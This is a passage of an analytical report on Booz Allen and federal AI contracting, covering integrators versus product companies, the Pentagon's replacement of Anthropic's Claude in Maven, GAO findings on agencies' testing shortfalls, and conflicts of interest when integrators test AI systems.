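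The usual reply to the displacement argument is that agencies still need people to install the products. An agency has to clean its data, connect the software to old systems, meet security rules and train its staff. The officials who told GAO that services mattered more than algorithms would probably agree. Integrators partner with Palantir to do this kind of work, supplying the labor while Palantir keeps the license revenue.

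This reply shows that agencies need integration, but not that they will buy it from integrators. Palantir, for example, sends its own engineers to customers. AI may also reduce the labor that each installation takes, and the integrators' own automation tools are also meant to do this. Booz Allen could remain necessary to a program and still earn less from it.

The rules are also changing in the product companies' favor. The defense authorization act of December 2025 exempted "nontraditional" contractors, broadly those new to standard defense contracting, from some compliance requirements. Booz Allen warns that the continued focus on new entrants could make direct awards to firms like itself less likely. This risk follows from a change Congress has already made, although companies also list many risks that never materialize.

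For now, displacement looks more like a risk to Booz Allen's future growth than the cause of its recent decline. It would become the better explanation if national security revenue excluding billable expenses began to fall while defense budgets held steady.

### What analysts and investors expect

Analysts who write about the move to products have commercial interests in the subject. TBR, for example, sells research to technology companies, including the kind it writes about. Its account of integrators and Palantir is useful for showing which companies work together, but a partnership can last for years without producing much revenue.

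OptimistFi, a stock-analysis site whose view appears in Walen's article, argues that last year was a temporary reset in government purchasing and in Booz Allen's mix of work, and that the firm has not permanently lost its growth or pricing power. The site bases this on financial results, especially the small decline in revenue excluding billable expenses, and doesn't test any technology. It concedes that revenue is still falling and that higher guidance doesn't prove steady growth will return. The article promotes OptimistFi's listings of stock-based futures, so the site has an interest in getting readers to trade.

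Investors have become more pessimistic. Booz Allen paid an average of about $112 a share for its own stock in the June quarter of 2025 and about $78 a year later, a drop of 30%. Share prices reflect expected earnings, along with interest rates and the general mood of the market. Investors may think Booz Allen's AI work is excellent and still expect agencies to buy less of it or pay less for it.

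## Who builds government AI and who tests it

If software takes over some of the work that integrators bill by the hour, checking that software could become a bigger part of their business. Booz Allen already offers this service, but it also helps agencies install AI and partners with companies that make it.

### The layers of one system

The Maven Smart System, which the US military uses to sort and analyze intelligence, involves at least five parties. A model developer supplies the language model. Anthropic did this with its Claude models until the Pentagon switched this year to other models, including OpenAI's and xAI's. Palantir supplies the platform that connects the model to military data, and an integrator installs it. A tester measures how often the system is wrong, and a government official decides whether it may run on a military network.

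The same layers exist in most government AI systems:

| Layer | Main organizations | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Model | OpenAI, Google, xAI, Anthropic | Four Pentagon agreements with $200m ceilings (2025) |
| Platform | Palantir, Anduril | Palantir's Army agreement, $10bn ceiling (2025) |
| Integration | Booz Allen, Leidos, SAIC, CACI, Accenture Federal | Booz Allen's $800m Pentagon order (2020) |
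| Testing | Government test offices, MITRE, contractors | Pentagon agreements with 79 vendors, up to $15m each |
| Authorization | Agency officials | A government decision, not a contract |

The General Services Administration (GSA, 2020) awarded Booz Allen an $800 million order on behalf of the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, then the Pentagon's AI office. Over five years, the firm was to deliver AI products for military operations.

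Testing is harder to trace. An Army contracting office signed the agreements with 79 vendors for the same Pentagon AI office, JAIC, to speed up the purchase of AI testing. The agreements' ceilings total almost $1.2 billion, but they don't show how much testing the Pentagon bought. GAO also found a contract for test and evaluation services in the Army's Project Linchpin, which provides shared AI infrastructure.

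Federal rules require the research centers MITRE runs to be free of conflicts of interest and generally bar them from competing with companies. That makes MITRE a plausible independent tester, although it depends on the same agencies as the companies for its income.

The government has its own testers. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation plans to evaluate the security of commercial models with other agencies. The Pentagon's operational test office checks whether new equipment works in realistic conditions. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, told DefenseScoop that the Pentagon had cut that office in half, and that testing normally takes much longer than the Pentagon took to make its four awards to AI companies. The Pentagon could still have tested the companies' systems after making the awards and before deploying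 them, but a smaller office will find it harder to keep up.

### Security approval and reliable behavior

Before an agency uses an AI system, an official normally has to grant it an authorization to operate. The official mainly judges the system's security, considering who can get into it, how it protects data and whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

Suppose a system that summarizes intelligence reports has strong encryption and no known security holes, and it gets its authorization. But in one summary out of fifty, it leaves out the word "unconfirmed." A security review could easily miss this. To find it, a tester would have to run the system on many reports and compare each summary with the original.

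According to GAO's summary of White House budget office guidance, agencies should obtain an authorization before they deploy AI, but the guidance only encourages them to test it before awarding a contract and throughout its use.

Booz Allen mostly advertises security services. Its marketing page *Super Intelligence Security* ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for AI) lists vulnerability assessments, security engineering, research and red-teaming, which means trying to make a system fail or misbehave. The firm says its red teams use penetration-testing tools, which security specialists use to break into computer systems. Such a team might trick a model into revealing secret data, but it might not notice the missing "unconfirmed." The list also doesn't show whether any agency has bought these services.

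Booz Allen beat three other bidders for an assurance agreement with the Defense Information Systems Agency that has a total value of $100 million, according to OrangeSlices AI, a contracting news site. The agency obligated no money at the time of the award. The agreement is for the "enterprise mission assurance support service," a Pentagon system for managing cybersecurity authorizations. One order under it, listed by HigherGov, is worth up to $7.4 million over four years and supports a program that certifies contractors' cybersecurity. The descriptions of the agreement and the order don't mention AI, so the $100 million shouldn't be counted as AI testing.

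The documented work of Booz Allen's rivals is similar. Palantir's FedStart program handles the security approval process for other software vendors, according to TBR's *Anthropic, OpenAI and Palantir*. Palantir prepares the compliance documents, monitors the security controls and deals with the officials who grant authorization. Accenture Federal's partnership with OpenAI includes help with FedRAMP, the government's security approval program for cloud services, as Lyons-Burt (2026) reports in *Booz Allen Hamilton, OpenAI Team Up to Accelerate Secure AI*. Companies probably emphasize security approval partly because they can't sell without it, but none of this work measures how often a model makes mistakes.

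### What happened when the Pentagon dropped Claude

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows how much platforms and integrators depend on the companies that supply their models. Anthropic's contracts barred customers from using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth told his department to require "any lawful use" terms in AI contracts, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a summary of a court opinion. Anthropic refused to accept those terms.

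According to Fortune (2026), the Pentagon argued that a vendor must not "insert itself into the chain of command" by restricting lawful uses. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that the company's limits concerned broad areas of use, not operational decisions. Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply chain risk, and on March 6 the department ordered the removal of its products within 180 days, or by early September.

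That deadline was too short. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, had said in March that it would take more than a month even to begin moving military operations in Iran to other models, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). On September 10, Under Secretary Emil Michael said that about 90% of the work on classified systems had moved and that Palantir's work had moved months earlier. He also called it a mistake that the Pentagon had been "solely reliant on one model," as Vincent (2026) reports in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*.

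Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, said in October that the Pentagon had replaced Anthropic's AI with no operational impact (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*). Michael said Maven users preferred the newer ChatGPT models to Claude and found xAI's Grok faster. Both men had reason to make the change look easy, and speed and popularity do not measure accuracy. As Scientific American pointed out, every model fails in its own ways. Users who had learned to spot Claude's mistakes would have to learn those of its replacements, and testers would have to repeat their work.

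The switch disrupted Palantir's work, but Palantir kept its place in Maven while its model supplier lost the business. Platforms and integrators seem to need a good model more than any particular one, at least while several companies offer good models. Replacing a model still costs money, and an integrator on a fixed-price contract might have to bear that cost.

Changing suppliers also does not necessarily free the military from suppliers' conditions. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic’s* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company's agreement to put models on the Pentagon's classified network reflected principles against domestic mass surveillance and for human responsibility for the use of force.

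The ban's scope was also unclear at first. Bloomberg Government's *US Bars Anthropic Products From Agencies, Contractors* (2026) reported that Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to bar contractors from any commercial activity with Anthropic. According to TBR, Anthropic argued that the legal restriction covered only the use of Claude in direct Pentagon work. The broader ban would be much more disruptive for a firm like Booz Allen, which also has commercial clients.

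The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two different laws, and the courts have disagreed about the designations. In August, a federal judge in California found that one was unlawful retaliation (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). On September 25, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other 2–1, which lets the Pentagon keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' defense work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

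On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Vincent reported on October 21 that a bipartisan group of 17 former officials had supported the company in a brief warning that the ruling would "threaten all defense contractors." The request was still pending on November 20, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably grant it.

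### Why agencies struggle to check what they buy

Agencies need experts to test AI models, and GAO found a shortage of them. Officials at all five agencies it examined reported too little access to experts such as data scientists and software engineers. At the Department of Veterans Affairs, officials working on a system to support benefits decisions struggled even to set criteria for choosing a vendor. Officials buying a tool to detect cyber threats said the shortage had delayed their purchase.

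Data rights were another problem. Disaster-relief officials hadn't obtained the rights to an AI system's damage assessments when they signed the contract, so they couldn't share them with federal and state partners. The intelligence agency that runs part of the Maven program held a two-day meeting on data rights, and its officials still wanted more training afterward. Data rights also affect testing, because an agency that can't give a system's outputs to an outside tester has to rely more on its vendor.

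GAO also listed slow purchasing, vague requirements, pricing, and testing as common difficulties. Sometimes an agency sets no AI requirements because it didn't intend to buy AI. For example, the General Services Administration bought software for tracking building maintenance, and the vendor added a chatbot. GAO warned that buying AI this way, without suitable contract terms, raises the risk of unexpected costs and "model drift," a decline in reliability over time.

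Agencies could learn from one another's mistakes, but GAO found that four of them weren't systematically collecting lessons from their AI purchases. All four agreed to start. Until agencies have more experts of their own, they will need contractors to do much of the testing, and they will have trouble judging whether those contractors are impartial.

### The OpenAI partnership and conflicts of interest

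On June 29, Booz Allen (2026) announced a partnership with OpenAI to deploy AI for defense, intelligence and commercial customers. The companies will share "mission and model insights," and Booz Allen's engineers will get training and information about OpenAI's product plans. Lyons-Burt reports that this support should help the engineers evaluate new models as well as install them. The companies disclosed no financial terms.

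The partnership could make Booz Allen a better tester, since people who know a model well may find faults that outsiders miss. It could also make the firm less willing to report them. Under government contracting law, this is an organizational conflict of interest, in which a contractor's other business gives it an unfair advantage or makes it less impartial. Such a conflict can arise from relationships with other companies as well as from a firm's own products.

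Lawyers usually distinguish three kinds of conflict. Suppose an agency wants to choose between OpenAI's model and Google's, and Booz Allen already works there.

- **Unequal access to information:** Booz Allen's staff see Google's confidential prices or the agency's unpublished plans, and the firm uses them to help OpenAI win.
- **Biased ground rules:** Booz Allen writes the requirements for the purchase and favors features that OpenAI's model happens to have.
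- **Impaired objectivity:** The agency pays Booz Allen to test the two models, while Booz Allen expects to earn more from installing OpenAI's.

The Federal Acquisition Regulation, the main set of federal purchasing rules, requires contracting officers to identify potential conflicts of interest early and to avoid, neutralize or mitigate significant ones before awarding a contract. Senior officials can grant a waiver.

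The remedy depends on the problem. For unequal information, a firm can keep staff who have seen confidential material off the bid, or the agency can give all bidders the same information. If Booz Allen wrote the requirements, the agency can exclude it from the later competition. Separating two teams does little for impaired objectivity, because both work for the same company. It is better to have a different firm or government staff run the test.

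The conflict-of-interest rules are changing as part of a wider overhaul of the Federal Acquisition Regulation. GAO reported in April 2026 that agencies were adopting new text through their own guidance and that formal rulemaking would come later. The Pentagon's 2025 agreements with four AI companies are "other transactions," which generally fall outside the regulation, so the department may have to write its own protections against conflicts into them.

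Booz Allen's partnership with OpenAI has not led to any documented conflict of interest. The company's announcement doesn't mention any contract to assess OpenAI's models for an agency, and its documented assurance work for the Defense Information Systems Agency is about cybersecurity. The announcement also doesn't mention safeguards against conflicts, but firms usually agree on those with the agency for each contract, often without publishing them.

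### Can integrators be independent testers?

Integrators can reasonably claim to be more neutral than product companies. If Booz Allen can install several companies' models, it has less to lose when one model fails a test. Its revenue still comes almost entirely from services, so it has few products of its own to protect.

Booz Allen's partnerships weaken this claim. Besides its partnership with Booz Allen, OpenAI has partnerships with Leidos and Accenture Federal, according to Lyons-Burt, so an agency that wanted an integrator with no formal tie to OpenAI would have to rule out three of the five compared here. Booz Allen also partners with Palantir and sells its own cybersecurity tools, which it could hardly judge impartially against a rival's.

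A firm with many partners would depend less on any one of them, but it would still have an interest in deploying something. An integrator might compare OpenAI's model fairly with Google's and still be reluctant to tell an agency that neither is good enough, because it would then have nothing to install.

Palantir and Anduril have a more direct interest in the results when they test their own systems. They should still do so, since they know the software best and can fix the problems they find. But an agency takes a risk if it relies only on the vendor's tests. It can reduce that risk by keeping test cases the vendor has never seen or by hiring a tester with no stake in the sale.

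An integrator could be an independent tester if it didn't help build the system and won't be paid to install or run it. When Booz Allen tests a system that its engineers installed, it has much the same conflict of interest as Palantir would have if it tested Maven.
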